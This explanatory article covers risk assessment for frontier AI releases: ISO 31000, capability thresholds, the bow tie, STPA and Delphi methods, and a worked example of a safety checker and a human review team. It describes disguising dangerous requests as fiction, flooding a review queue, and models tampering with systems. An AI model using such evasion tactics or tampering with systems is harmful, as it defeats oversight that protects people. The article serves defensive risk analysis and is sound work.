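# Structured risk assessment and probability estimates for AI companies' release decisions

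## How AI companies assess risk before a release

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity could do, how likely and how severe that harm would be, and whether to accept it. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks have long done it routinely. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now do some version of it before they release a model to their own staff or to the public. They usually start by testing what the model can do. If the tests find a dangerous ability, the company adds protections and then decides whether to go ahead. This process has some of the parts of risk assessment in older industries but lacks others.

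### The three steps of a risk assessment

The usual reference is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a sixteen-page set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It applies to organisations of any kind and size. It is guidance only, and companies cannot be certified for following it. Its companion, IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), briefly summarises a range of assessment techniques and gives advice on choosing among them.

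ISO divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO's definitions unchanged. Identification means "finding, recognizing and describing risks", and includes looking for risk sources, which are anything that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination. Analysis means understanding a risk and determining its level, which ISO defines as the combination of consequences and their likelihood. Evaluation means comparing that level with the organisation's criteria for what it will accept.

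In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. During risk identification, staff read complaints about earlier models and talk to pharmacists. The risk source they find is that the model occasionally gives a wrong dose as confidently as a correct one. The event they fear is a parent giving a child too much of a painkiller, and the consequence is the child going to hospital.

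A company can estimate how much harm a model's errors would cause. Suppose people ask the model a million questions a month about doses of children's medicine, and it gets one in 10,000 dangerously wrong. That makes 100 dangerous answers a month. If one user in ten acts on the answer without checking the packet, 10 children receive an overdose. If one in ten of those overdoses is serious, one child a month goes to hospital, or twelve a year.

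The company can't judge whether twelve admissions a year is acceptable until someone sets a limit. If it decided beforehand to accept no more than one a year, the chatbot fails the evaluation. The company can then try to reduce the risk, which ISO treats as a separate activity called risk treatment. It might add a filter that catches 95% of dosing questions and shows the official leaflet instead. The expected number of admissions falls to 0.6 a year, and the chatbot passes when the company evaluates it again. Risk managers call the remaining 0.6 the residual risk.

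ISO's definitions don't require the company to use numbers. Likelihood can be a probability or a word such as "occasional", and many organisations use words. ISO also defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This covers gains as well as losses and lets the organisation choose the objectives, so a company could follow ISO 31000 well while assessing only risks to its own revenue. For this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) keeps the overall structure of ISO 31000 but takes much of the content from a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines risk as the probability and severity of harm to people.

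### Capability thresholds

AI companies organise their release decisions around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent an unwanted event or limit its effects.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches "High", OpenAI does not release it until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the process. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model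 is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

For over a year no OpenAI model reached the upper level. Then, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security holes and work out attacks on them, even in well-defended targets, without a human directing each step. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the rules themselves.

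Thresholds are practical because a company can measure what a model does in its own laboratory before release, whereas it can only guess how many criminals will try to misuse the model. But a capability score describes a risk source, not the size of the risk. In the chatbot example, it corresponds to the one answer in 10,000 that is dangerously wrong. To tell whether to expect twelve hospital admissions a year or none, the company also needs to know how many people ask, how many check the packet and whether the filter works. The risk from hacking skill likewise depends on who gets access to the model, what they want, how well their targets defend themselves and how much misuse the safeguards stop. A mediocre model with several hundred million users may therefore carry much more risk than a very capable one that five researchers use in a sealed environment.

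Whether a model has crossed a warning threshold and how much risk it poses are separate questions. Anthropic, for example, has a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

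A company can rely on forecasts as well as measurements when it decides whether it has crossed a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In a filing for investors, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that it did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

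OpenAI's advisory group does consider more than the capability score when it assesses residual risk. At the evaluation step, however, the phrase "sufficiently minimised" leaves the acceptable level of risk to the judgement of the people making the decision, whereas a company following ISO's scheme would have written down its criteria first. Ziosi and colleagues find many such mismatches and conclude that emerging safety practices at AI companies often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

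### Ten techniques from older industries

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to find established risk assessment techniques that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett were researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. By "AGI companies" they meant firms such as OpenAI whose stated goal is to build AI that matches or outperforms people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They focused on catastrophes, which they loosely defined as events that cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order.

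The researchers started with the list of techniques in IEC 31010 and added others from guidelines, textbooks and conversations with risk managers, for a total of more than 100. They excluded techniques that suit only business risks or neglect rare but extreme events. They also excluded many methods for hardware reliability, as well as methods for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe if an employee got it wrong. Among the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle complex interactions between events, combine different people's views and give some clarity about the future. Where several methods were very similar, they kept one.

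Two of these exclusions were conditional. Koessler and Schuett wanted to reconsider the human-reliability methods if employees ever had to oversee a dangerous AI system, and the hardware methods if companies came to use one AI system to keep another in check. Both conditions look much closer to being met now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models and on classifiers that block unwanted actions, and presumably somebody has to respond when such a monitor raises an alarm. A review that applied the same criteria today might well include more methods.

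The ten survivors follow, with the strength of the recommendation that Koessler and Schuett attached to each.

| Technique | Step | What a company does | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Identification | Develops several plausible futures and looks for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Identification | Draws a diagram from a risk back to its causes by repeatedly asking "why?" | Recommended |
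| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | Sorts known risks into categories and looks for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Causal mapping | Analysis | Draws a map of events and of how they influence each other | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | Collects experts' forecasts, shares the reasons anonymously and asks again | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Analysis | Asks experts how each event would change the likelihood of the others | Encouraged |
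| Bow tie analysis | Analysis | Maps the safeguards between an unwanted event and its causes and consequences | Recommended |
| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Analysis | Models how people and machines control a system, then looks for ways that control could fail | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Evaluation | Gives staff standard questions to answer before a recurring decision | Encouraged |
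| Risk matrices | Evaluation | Rates each risk by likelihood and severity in a single table | Strongly recommended |

The ratings reflect effort as well as value. Cross-impact analysis and STPA, the two most complicated methods on the list, both got the lowest rating. Koessler and Schuett did not try any of the ten methods on an actual model, so the ratings are judgements about fit and are not based on results from AI.

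In scenario analysis, a company picks a few driving forces, such as the number of competitors or the strictness of regulation, combines them into different futures and thinks through the dangers of each. There is little evidence that these scenarios come true, so they are used for preparation rather than prediction. A taxonomy of risks helps a company notice ones it has overlooked, but it takes a lot of work (one that Google DeepMind researchers made for language models has 23 authors). It will also still miss some risks, which is why Koessler and Schuett want companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk. Checklists let a large company spread risk evaluation across its staff, with rules such as "if X, consult management", but they leave out whatever their designers did not think of.

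### When to assess, and with what

Koessler and Schuett argued that risk assessment is particularly important before release, but that companies should start before they train a model. They recommended assessing risk before smaller trial runs, the main training run, later fine-tuning, and even tests for dangerous abilities, since a capable model could do damage during a test. They also recommended regular assessments, independent of any particular decision.

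This advice drew on a survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what the companies should do, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Of the respondents, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly that companies should assess risks before deployment, and nobody disagreed. The average rating was 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. For the statement that companies should assess risks before training, 94% agreed and the average rating was 1.6. At the time, Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about any company assessing risks before training.

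These percentages should be treated with caution because the statements were abstract and easy to agree with. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each one. The organisers chose the sample, probably favouring people they knew, and drew mostly on AI safety and governance rather than aviation or nuclear engineering. Some of the less enthusiastic answers are more informative. About a quarter of respondents chose "I don't know" when asked whether companies should adopt an enterprise risk management framework such as ISO 31000, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that many had never encountered such frameworks. The statement that companies should treat internal deployment much like external deployment received an average score of only 1.0.

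Practice has since moved towards the early assessment that the experts favoured. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this, more than three years after the survey.

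Koessler and Schuett also advised using several techniques on the same decision. IEC 31010 recommends the same for novel and complex issues where experience is scarce. Some methods provide inputs for others. A taxonomy supplies the questions for a checklist, and a Delphi exercise can supply the likelihoods for a risk matrix. Other methods complement each other, such as scenario analysis, which works forwards from the present, and the fishbone method, which works backwards from the harm. Koessler and Schuett regarded tests of the model itself as necessary too. They also warned that these methods can give untrained users a false sense of security, and that running an assessment is often easier and cheaper than acting on its results.

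In their review, Koessler and Schuett preferred qualitative techniques overall, because AI catastrophes have no track record from which to calculate a frequency. But they thought companies should at least try to quantify risks, since a number makes a concern concrete and lets people compare risks. For cross-impact analysis, they advised asking experts for probabilities instead of ratings on a scale.

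Companies' published assessments still rely heavily on words rather than numbers. Anthropic's report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, uses terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" for its main claims. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating for a class of smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models. Outsiders can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

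## Tracing causes and failed safeguards in a model release

Before a company can estimate how likely a harm is, it needs to work out how the harm would happen and which safeguards would have to fail. The fishbone method lists the causes. Bow tie analysis adds the safeguards, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) adds the people and machines that operate them. Each method is slower and harder than the one before, so it is useful to compare what they find in the same release.

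*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) briefly outlines an example of a release in which two safeguards fail. An automated checker compares a language model's answers with company policy, and a monitoring team can override the checker. Someone disguises a dangerous request, the checker approves the answer, and the team steps in too late.

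Touzet and colleagues do not describe how the two safeguards work, so this example assumes that the checker gives every answer a danger score from 0 to 100. Users see answers that score below 70. The checker blocks the rest and puts the whole conversation in a queue for the monitoring team. The team reads the conversation, including earlier answers that got through, and can suspend the user's account. It also chooses the cut-off. The company fears that a user will obtain dangerous instructions and hurt people with them.

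### The fishbone method

To draw a fishbone (or Ishikawa) diagram, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the end of a horizontal line, as the head of the fish. The main categories of cause branch off the line like ribs. Within each category, the analyst keeps asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. Koessler and Schuett give the example of a failed tyre on a plane. One cause, under equipment, is that the tyres did not match because someone had replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

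In the model release, the head of the fish is "a user obtains dangerous instructions". With four categories, the ribs might look like this:

- The model: Why could it write the instructions at all? They were in its training data. Why? The company had removed only documents that contained obvious keywords.
- The checker: Why did it approve the answer? It gave the answer a score of 55. Why so low? The user had asked for a scene in a novel, and the company had tested the checker mostly on plain requests.
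- The monitoring team: Why did it not stop the user sooner? A later answer in the same conversation scored 75, which put the conversation in the queue, but the team read it two days late. Why? The queue was full of false alarms.
- Management: Why did nobody read the queue over the weekend? Managers had budgeted for weekday staff only.

The result depends heavily on the categories. Manufacturers often use some of the "6Ms", which include machinery, manpower, methods and management. If the company had left out management, it might never have asked about weekends. Koessler and Schuett also describe a version that uses the stages of a product's development, in order, as categories. For a model, these could run from collecting data to monitoring after release.

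*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example, with "AI systems generate toxic content" as the head. One branch is toxic training data, and another is a successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's safety training.

The method is quick, and people who use it are less likely to overlook a cause than people who simply brainstorm. But Koessler and Schuett warn that asking "why?" does not always produce new ideas about a problem people have already thought about for a long time. The diagram also cannot show causes that reinforce each other, because all its arrows point towards the head.

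### Causal mapping

To make a causal map, a group lists events related to a problem, puts similar ones together and draws arrows to show which events influence which. The group then looks for loops and for events with many arrows.

Staff at the company might draw a loop that begins with the long queue. The queue delays the team in suspending people who misuse the model, which gives those people more time to find disguises that work and to share them. More people then try the disguises, some of them clumsily enough for the checker to flag, and the queue gets longer. The fishbone showed the long queue only as a cause of the harm, but the map shows that it is also an effect. This suggests that hiring two more reviewers early could keep the company from needing ten later.

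Koessler and Schuett think causal mapping may be particularly helpful for studying competition between AI companies, where each company's decisions affect the others'. They cite a published map of AI regulation with a loop in which ineffective rules reduce support for new ones. With suitable software, people can contribute remotely and anonymously, which might help experts from rival companies work together. But a causal map normally contains no likelihoods, and it does not systematically show safeguards.

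### Bow tie analysis

A bow tie diagram has the unwanted event at its centre, causes on the left and consequences on the right. Preventive safeguards, which are meant to stop the event, go between each cause and the event. Reactive safeguards, which are meant to limit the damage, go between the event and each consequence. More elaborate versions also show what could weaken each safeguard, and activities such as audits and training that keep the safeguards working.

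For the release, with "a user obtains dangerous instructions" as the knot, part of the diagram might contain the following.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Safeguard | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | The model learned the material in training | The company filters the training data | The material is spread over many harmless-looking documents |
| Left | A user disguises a dangerous request | The checker blocks answers that score 70 or more | The company tested the checker mostly on plain requests |
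| Left | A suspended user opens a new account | Staff verify the identity of new customers | The user has stolen someone's documents |
| Right | The user asks follow-up questions | The team reads flagged conversations and suspends accounts | The queue is long |
| Right | The user tells others how to disguise requests | Staff watch public forums and update the checker | The users share the trick privately |
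| Right | The user prepares to hurt someone | The company alerts the police | Nobody at the company knows whom to call |

A blank cell may be the most useful part of such a table because it shows a company what it has not considered. For example, a company that has never thought about contacting the police will notice this when it tries to fill in the last row. The fishbone diagram would not have revealed the gap because it doesn't cover what happens after the unwanted event.

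Whether a safeguard counts as preventive or reactive depends on which event is at the knot. Gipiškis and colleagues put a model that provides dangerous information there, so they count output filtering as reactive. In the table above, the unwanted event happens only when the user receives the answer, so the checker is preventive. Either choice can work, but a company that switches between them may count one filter as two safeguards.

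Koessler and Schuett sketch another bow tie for users who get round limits on how many requests they can send. The causes include stolen access keys, and one preventive safeguard is a cap on the number of devices that can use a key at once. A possible consequence is that people train other models on the many answers they collect, as some researchers had already done. Reactive safeguards include automated alerts about unusual activity.

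Bow ties combine two older diagrams: the fault tree, which traces the routes to an event, and the event tree, which traces what may follow. According to *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024), people have taught this simpler combined version for some forty years, and it is as popular as ever because the pictures give users something specific to discuss. Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies try bow ties before STPA. They also advise companies to guard some of the diagrams closely, since an attacker could use them to find weak points. Their main criticism is that a bow tie assumes a straight chain from cause to consequence and leaves out how safeguards affect each other.

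### STPA, step by step

STPA is meant for accidents that can happen even when every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software was supposed to shut down the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software's requirements did not include it. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up.

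Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines issue commands to keep a system within limits, and they need feedback to choose the right ones. In STPA, anyone or anything that issues commands is a controller, and a command is a control action. The analysis has four steps.

In the first step, the analyst lists the losses that the people involved will not accept. For the release, one loss is that someone gets hurt with the model's help, and another is that honest users can't get answers they need. The analyst then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions outside it. The hazards for the first loss are that the service shows a user dangerous instructions and that a user who has obtained such instructions still has access. The hazard for the second loss is that the service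 withholds harmless answers.

Leveson and Thomas say hazards should be things the operator can influence. A nuclear operator can control whether its plant releases radioactive material, but not the wind. An AI company can't control what users intend, so bad intentions count as an outside condition. The handbook suggests listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving the word "unsafe" out of them, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means.

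Each hazard then becomes a constraint. Some constraints prohibit the hazard, such as a rule that the service must not show dangerous instructions. Others apply if prevention fails. For example, if the service has shown dangerous instructions, the company must find out and cut off the user's access.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram with the controllers with the most authority at the top. Here, managers set the monitoring team's budget and policy. The team sets the checker's cut-off and suspends accounts. The checker approves or blocks the model's answers to the user. Downward arrows show these commands, and upward arrows show feedback. The checker receives the text of each answer, the team receives the queue, and the managers receive complaints and a weekly count of flagged conversations.

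Every controller also has what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, a picture of the current state of what it controls. The checker's process model is the danger score, and the team's is its impression of how much misuse is happening. An arrow does not mean that anyone obeys the command or that the feedback is correct; later steps examine both.

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds, and Leveson and Thomas say they can prove that no others exist.

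| How the command can be unsafe | Checker: block an answer | Monitoring team: suspend an account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | It does not block dangerous instructions when the user has disguised the request as fiction | It leaves an account open when the user has tried several disguises in a row |
| Giving it causes the hazard | It blocks first-aid advice when a child has swallowed bleach | It suspends a hospital's account when a doctor has asked about poisons |
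| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It blocks the answer when the user has already read half of it on the screen | It suspends the account when the user has already copied the instructions |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, since a block is a single act | It lifts the suspension when staff are still investigating |

Context matters because a command can be right at one moment and wrong at another. The analyst also includes commands that another safeguard would probably correct, because STPA is a worst-case method and the company does not want the checker to approve dangerous instructions, however good the team is.

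The fourth step is to work out why each of these things might happen. A controller can break down, follow a bad rule or receive a harmful command from another controller. It can also misjudge the situation because feedback is false, late, missing or misread. The analyst also looks for correct commands that have no effect, such as a suspension that does not end a session already open on the user's phone. Leveson and Thomas cover deliberate attacks by adding the possibility that an adversary interferes with a command or with feedback. For instance, an attacker could send thousands of crude requests to bury a serious one in the team's queue.

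### A failure in which nothing breaks

The team's command to raise the cut-off could also cause trouble. Suppose teachers complain that the checker keeps blocking ordinary chemistry questions. The team raises the cut-off from 70 to 80, and blocked answers fall from 500 a day to 200. Nearly all of the 300 extra answers released each day are harmless, but a few go to people who are only posing as students. If nothing else in those conversations scores 80 or more, nobody at the company will read them. The team sees a shorter queue, concludes that misuse is falling and raises the cut-off again.

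The checker blocks every answer that reaches the cut-off, and the team clears its queue each day, so neither has broken. A bow tie would show the checker as a sound safeguard on the left and the team as a sound safeguard on the right. The problem comes from two links between them. The team sets the checker's cut-off, and the checker supplies the team's only evidence about whether that cut-off is right. A bow tie has no standard place for either link. A careful analyst could list "cut-off too high" among the things that weaken the checker, but the procedure would not lead from there to the team's queue. A group drawing a causal map might include the loop these links form, if someone already suspected it.

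An STPA analyst would find this problem by following the method's usual steps. Raising the cut-off is unsafe when disguised requests are becoming more common. To avoid raising it then, the team needs to know how much misuse there is among the answers the checker approves, but the control structure has no arrow for that information.

One remedy is to show the team a sample of the approved answers that score between 70 and 79. A purely random sample of approved answers wouldn't help much. If the company releases a million answers a day, a random sample of 1,000 will contain on average only 0.3 of the 300 newly released ones.

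### Whether STPA finds more hazards

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the routes to an accident that older methods revealed and many more, often involving software, in much less time and for much less money. They are promoting a method they developed, so independent support would be valuable. Koessler and Schuett, drawing on a risk assessment textbook, report that the advantage is still contested and that STPA may reveal different causes rather than additional ones. If so, a company should use it alongside simpler methods.

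The best comparison in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) concerns a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a qualified team carried out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts look for departures from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. The study produced 436 recommended actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another unit stopped automatically, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team later applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. It found the causes of the accident and the corrective measures. Leveson reports that this team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

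The result is impressive, but the test favoured STPA because HAZOP had already missed something important at the plant. A fairer trial would also include plants where STPA had missed something, or would pick plants before anyone knew what would go wrong. Leveson lists many kinds of weakness that the HAZOP team did not adequately consider, including missing feedback and conflicts between controllers, but does not say whether the HAZOP team found anything that the STPA team overlooked. The test also covered only one chemical plant and did not compare STPA with bow tie analysis. Leveson admits that there are very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, and that the published ones often involve simple systems and STPA teams with little experience.

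Inexperienced teams may make STPA look worse than it is, but an AI company trying it for the first time would also be inexperienced. The experts at the fertiliser plant, by contrast, had each used their method for more than a decade. This difference in experience may explain why Leveson regards STPA as cheap while Koessler and Schuett call it time-consuming to learn and apply.

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett also complained that there was no standardised way to do STPA. Leveson now says that international standards exist and that the aviation, defence and car industries use the method widely. The last step still leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal procedure for it, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps in a finished analysis. Without such a procedure, two teams studying the same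 release could list quite different causes.

People have much less experience applying STPA to AI. Gipiškis and colleagues cite an STPA of image generators in which the losses include reduced quality and diversity, and the controllers include the people who label training images. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that companies and researchers still made comparatively little use of established hazard analysis methods for the most capable models. So the case for using STPA in a model release depends mainly on how well it suits systems that combine software and people, and on its results in other industries.

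### Leveson's objection to probabilities

STPA lists things that could go wrong without estimating how likely they are, which Leveson considers an advantage. In the traditional approach, engineers divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole. This works for valves and pumps, which wear out at rates engineers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually causes accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation they hadn't properly considered. Leveson thinks such accidents involve no random failure that could be given a probability, and that people don't fail at random either. Operators' bad decisions often result from misleading information from their instruments.

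Combining the estimates can add further error, because the result is accurate only if the parts behave in the system as they do in isolation and the analyst has understood how they affect each other. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent, or release hot gas, once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The battery malfunction also cut power to the aircraft's smoke-removal system, so this safeguard stopped working when the crew needed it.

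Leveson proposes defining risk by how well the controls keep a system within its safety limits, rather than by the failure rates of its parts. She also worries that engineers often calculate risk after they have finished most of the design, when changes are expensive and there is strong pressure not to find serious problems. An AI company that starts its risk assessment a week before a launch is in much the same position.

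Touzet and colleagues argue, by contrast, that with numbers a company can rank scenarios, see which step in a chain AI makes much more likely, state how confident it is, and compare the total risk with a limit. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking STPA's results by the importance of the losses they lead to, but in the model release, most of the serious entries lead to the same loss, that someone gets hurt. If the analysis produces 40 unsafe control actions and the engineers have time to fix five before launch, they can't choose those five by severity alone. They also can't tell from the list whether the company has met a limit such as one serious injury a year.

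Leveson might answer that the company should have designed out the 40 problems from the start. This is good advice for missing feedback, which is often easy to add, but less realistic for disguised requests, because no company knows how to recognise all of them. Some risk will remain at launch, and someone has to decide whether it is small enough.

Estimating that risk can still make sense even though software doesn't fail at random. The checker may always give the same answer the same score, but the company doesn't know what people will ask the model, and a probability can describe that uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues treat experts' probabilities as degrees of belief, which the experts revise as evidence comes in. They acknowledge that such figures can look more precise than they are, and that attackers learn. Someone whose first 100 attempts fail will be better informed on the next one,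 so last month's success rate may underestimate next month's.

Leveson's warning about combining estimates is harder to dismiss. Suppose tests show that the checker misses 1% of disguised requests, and that the monitoring team overlooks 10% of them when testers hand it the conversations directly. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 0.1% of disguised requests, or 10 out of 10,000, get past both safeguards. But the team only receives conversations in which the checker has flagged something. If each attacker sends just one request, the team never sees the requests that the checker misses, so 100 out of 10,000 get past both.

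The mistake is treating the two safeguards as independent, and the company can correct it and still use probability estimates. Touzet and colleagues agree with Leveson that adding up separate failure rates is not enough, and recommend models that represent how one event changes the probability of another. Here, the company needs to estimate how often the team catches a request that the checker has missed. The STPA diagram shows why, since the conversation can reach the team only through the checker.

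## The forecasters OpenAI consulted before launching GPT-4

Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked forecasters to predict how its competitors would react to the launch. A company has to rely on predictions for this because it can't test competitors' reactions the way it can test how often its monitoring team catches what an automated checker has missed.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model, has a short section on "acceleration risk". This is the risk that a launch could push AI developers into a race, so that safety standards fall, bad habits spread and more powerful AI arrives sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its date, its publicity and the way OpenAI would sell access to the model, would affect concrete indicators of this risk.

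The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the launch by a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had chosen the forecasters for their record in forecasting competitions, not for their knowledge of the AI industry.

The effect of the forecasts is unclear. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch partly because it worried about acceleration. It then released GPT-4 without waiting the further six months, and did not explain why in the card. It did explain its thinking on publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that a quiet announcement may not help much when people can easily try a model's new abilities for themselves. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had released the previous November.

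The card also gives only the direction of the predicted effects. Few companies would give up six months of sales to cut the chance of a competitor rushing out a model from 40% to 38%, but a cut to 15% would be a much stronger reason to delay. Without the figures, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable.

Even with the figures, nobody could fully check the forecasts, because OpenAI launched in March and no one can see how competitors would have reacted to a launch in September. If OpenAI had published the predictions about a March launch along with the indicators, outsiders could have scored those predictions and gained some idea of how far to trust the other forecasts.

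OpenAI separately evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the model would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products. It also listed many factors that could speed up a race, including government innovation policies and knowledge that scientists pass on informally. OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

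It is unclear whether any AI company has since published a comparable forecast about one of its own launches. Outside the companies, METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on how much AI progress would speed up if AI systems could automate AI research. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting records, predicted the speed-up and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. Like OpenAI's exercise, the survey asked "what if" questions, but it did not concern a particular release.

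### How the Delphi technique works

OpenAI did not describe how it collected or combined its forecasters' answers. For decisions like the GPT-4 launch, Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended the Delphi technique, which researchers at the American think tank RAND originally developed for military questions.

1. The organisers write questions about specific events within a specific period.
2. They send the questions to a panel, which can have anything from a handful of experts to more than a hundred.
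3. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
4. The organisers share the answers and reasons, or a summary of them, without revealing who wrote what.
5. The experts reconsider and answer again.

The organisers repeat the last two steps until the experts agree or stop changing their minds, which typically takes two to four rounds. The whole exercise can last from a couple of days to several months.

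Because the experts answer alone at first, they can't just follow whoever speaks first. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a famous one, and for the famous one to back down. The experts also need to see each other's reasons, because someone who sees only that four colleagues chose lower numbers has little to go on except the wish to fit in.

For a launch like GPT-4's, Koessler and Schuett suggested asking for the probabilities of specific reactions, such as a competitor releasing a similar model, existing competitors attracting more investment or somebody founding a new AI company. The organisers could then ask how much delays of different lengths would lower each probability. The answers would have supplied estimates of the size of a delay's effects, which are missing from OpenAI's system card.

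### A worked example with five experts

Suppose a company has five experts answer this question twice: "If we release our model next month, will our main competitor cut its safety tests short to release its own within 90 days?"

| Round | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Second | 5% | 8% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 10% | 13.6% |

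The gap between the highest and lowest answers has shrunk from 58 percentage points to 25. Whether this means the panel is getting closer to the truth depends on why Expert E lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%.

Perhaps E misremembered the competitor as having skipped its tests last year, and another expert's anonymous note pointed out that a different company had done so. In this case E has corrected a mistake, and the second round is better than the first. But perhaps E has heard from a friend at the competitor that managers have already booked a hall for the launch. E can't reveal this, and writes only "I expect a fast response". The others see little reason to change their estimates, so E, the best-informed member of the panel, loses confidence and abandons a good one. The numbers in the table are the same in both cases, so the company has to read the experts' reasons to judge which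 is more likely.

The company also needs a rule for combining the answers. Suppose it decided beforehand to postpone the launch if the probability was above 15%. In the first round, it would postpone if it used the mean (19.4%) but go ahead if it used the median (10%). In the second round, both are below the limit. A company using the mean would therefore reverse its decision between rounds, mostly because one person changed their mind.

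The median is the middle answer, so it stays at 10% whether E says 60% or 95%. This protects the company if E has misread the question, but it discards E's warning if E knows something the others don't. The mean includes the warning, with E's 60% contributing 12 of the 19.4 points. It makes sense if the company thinks each expert is equally likely to be the one with the right probability. Another rule is to multiply the five experts' odds and take the fifth root, which gives odds equivalent to a probability of about 12% in both rounds.

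None of these rules is always best, but a company that chooses one after seeing the answers can pick whichever favours the launch. The classical procedure doesn't specify which rule to use when experts still disagree at the end. The IDEA protocol, a later variant of Delphi, has a separate final step for combining answers.

### How accurate Delphi panels have been

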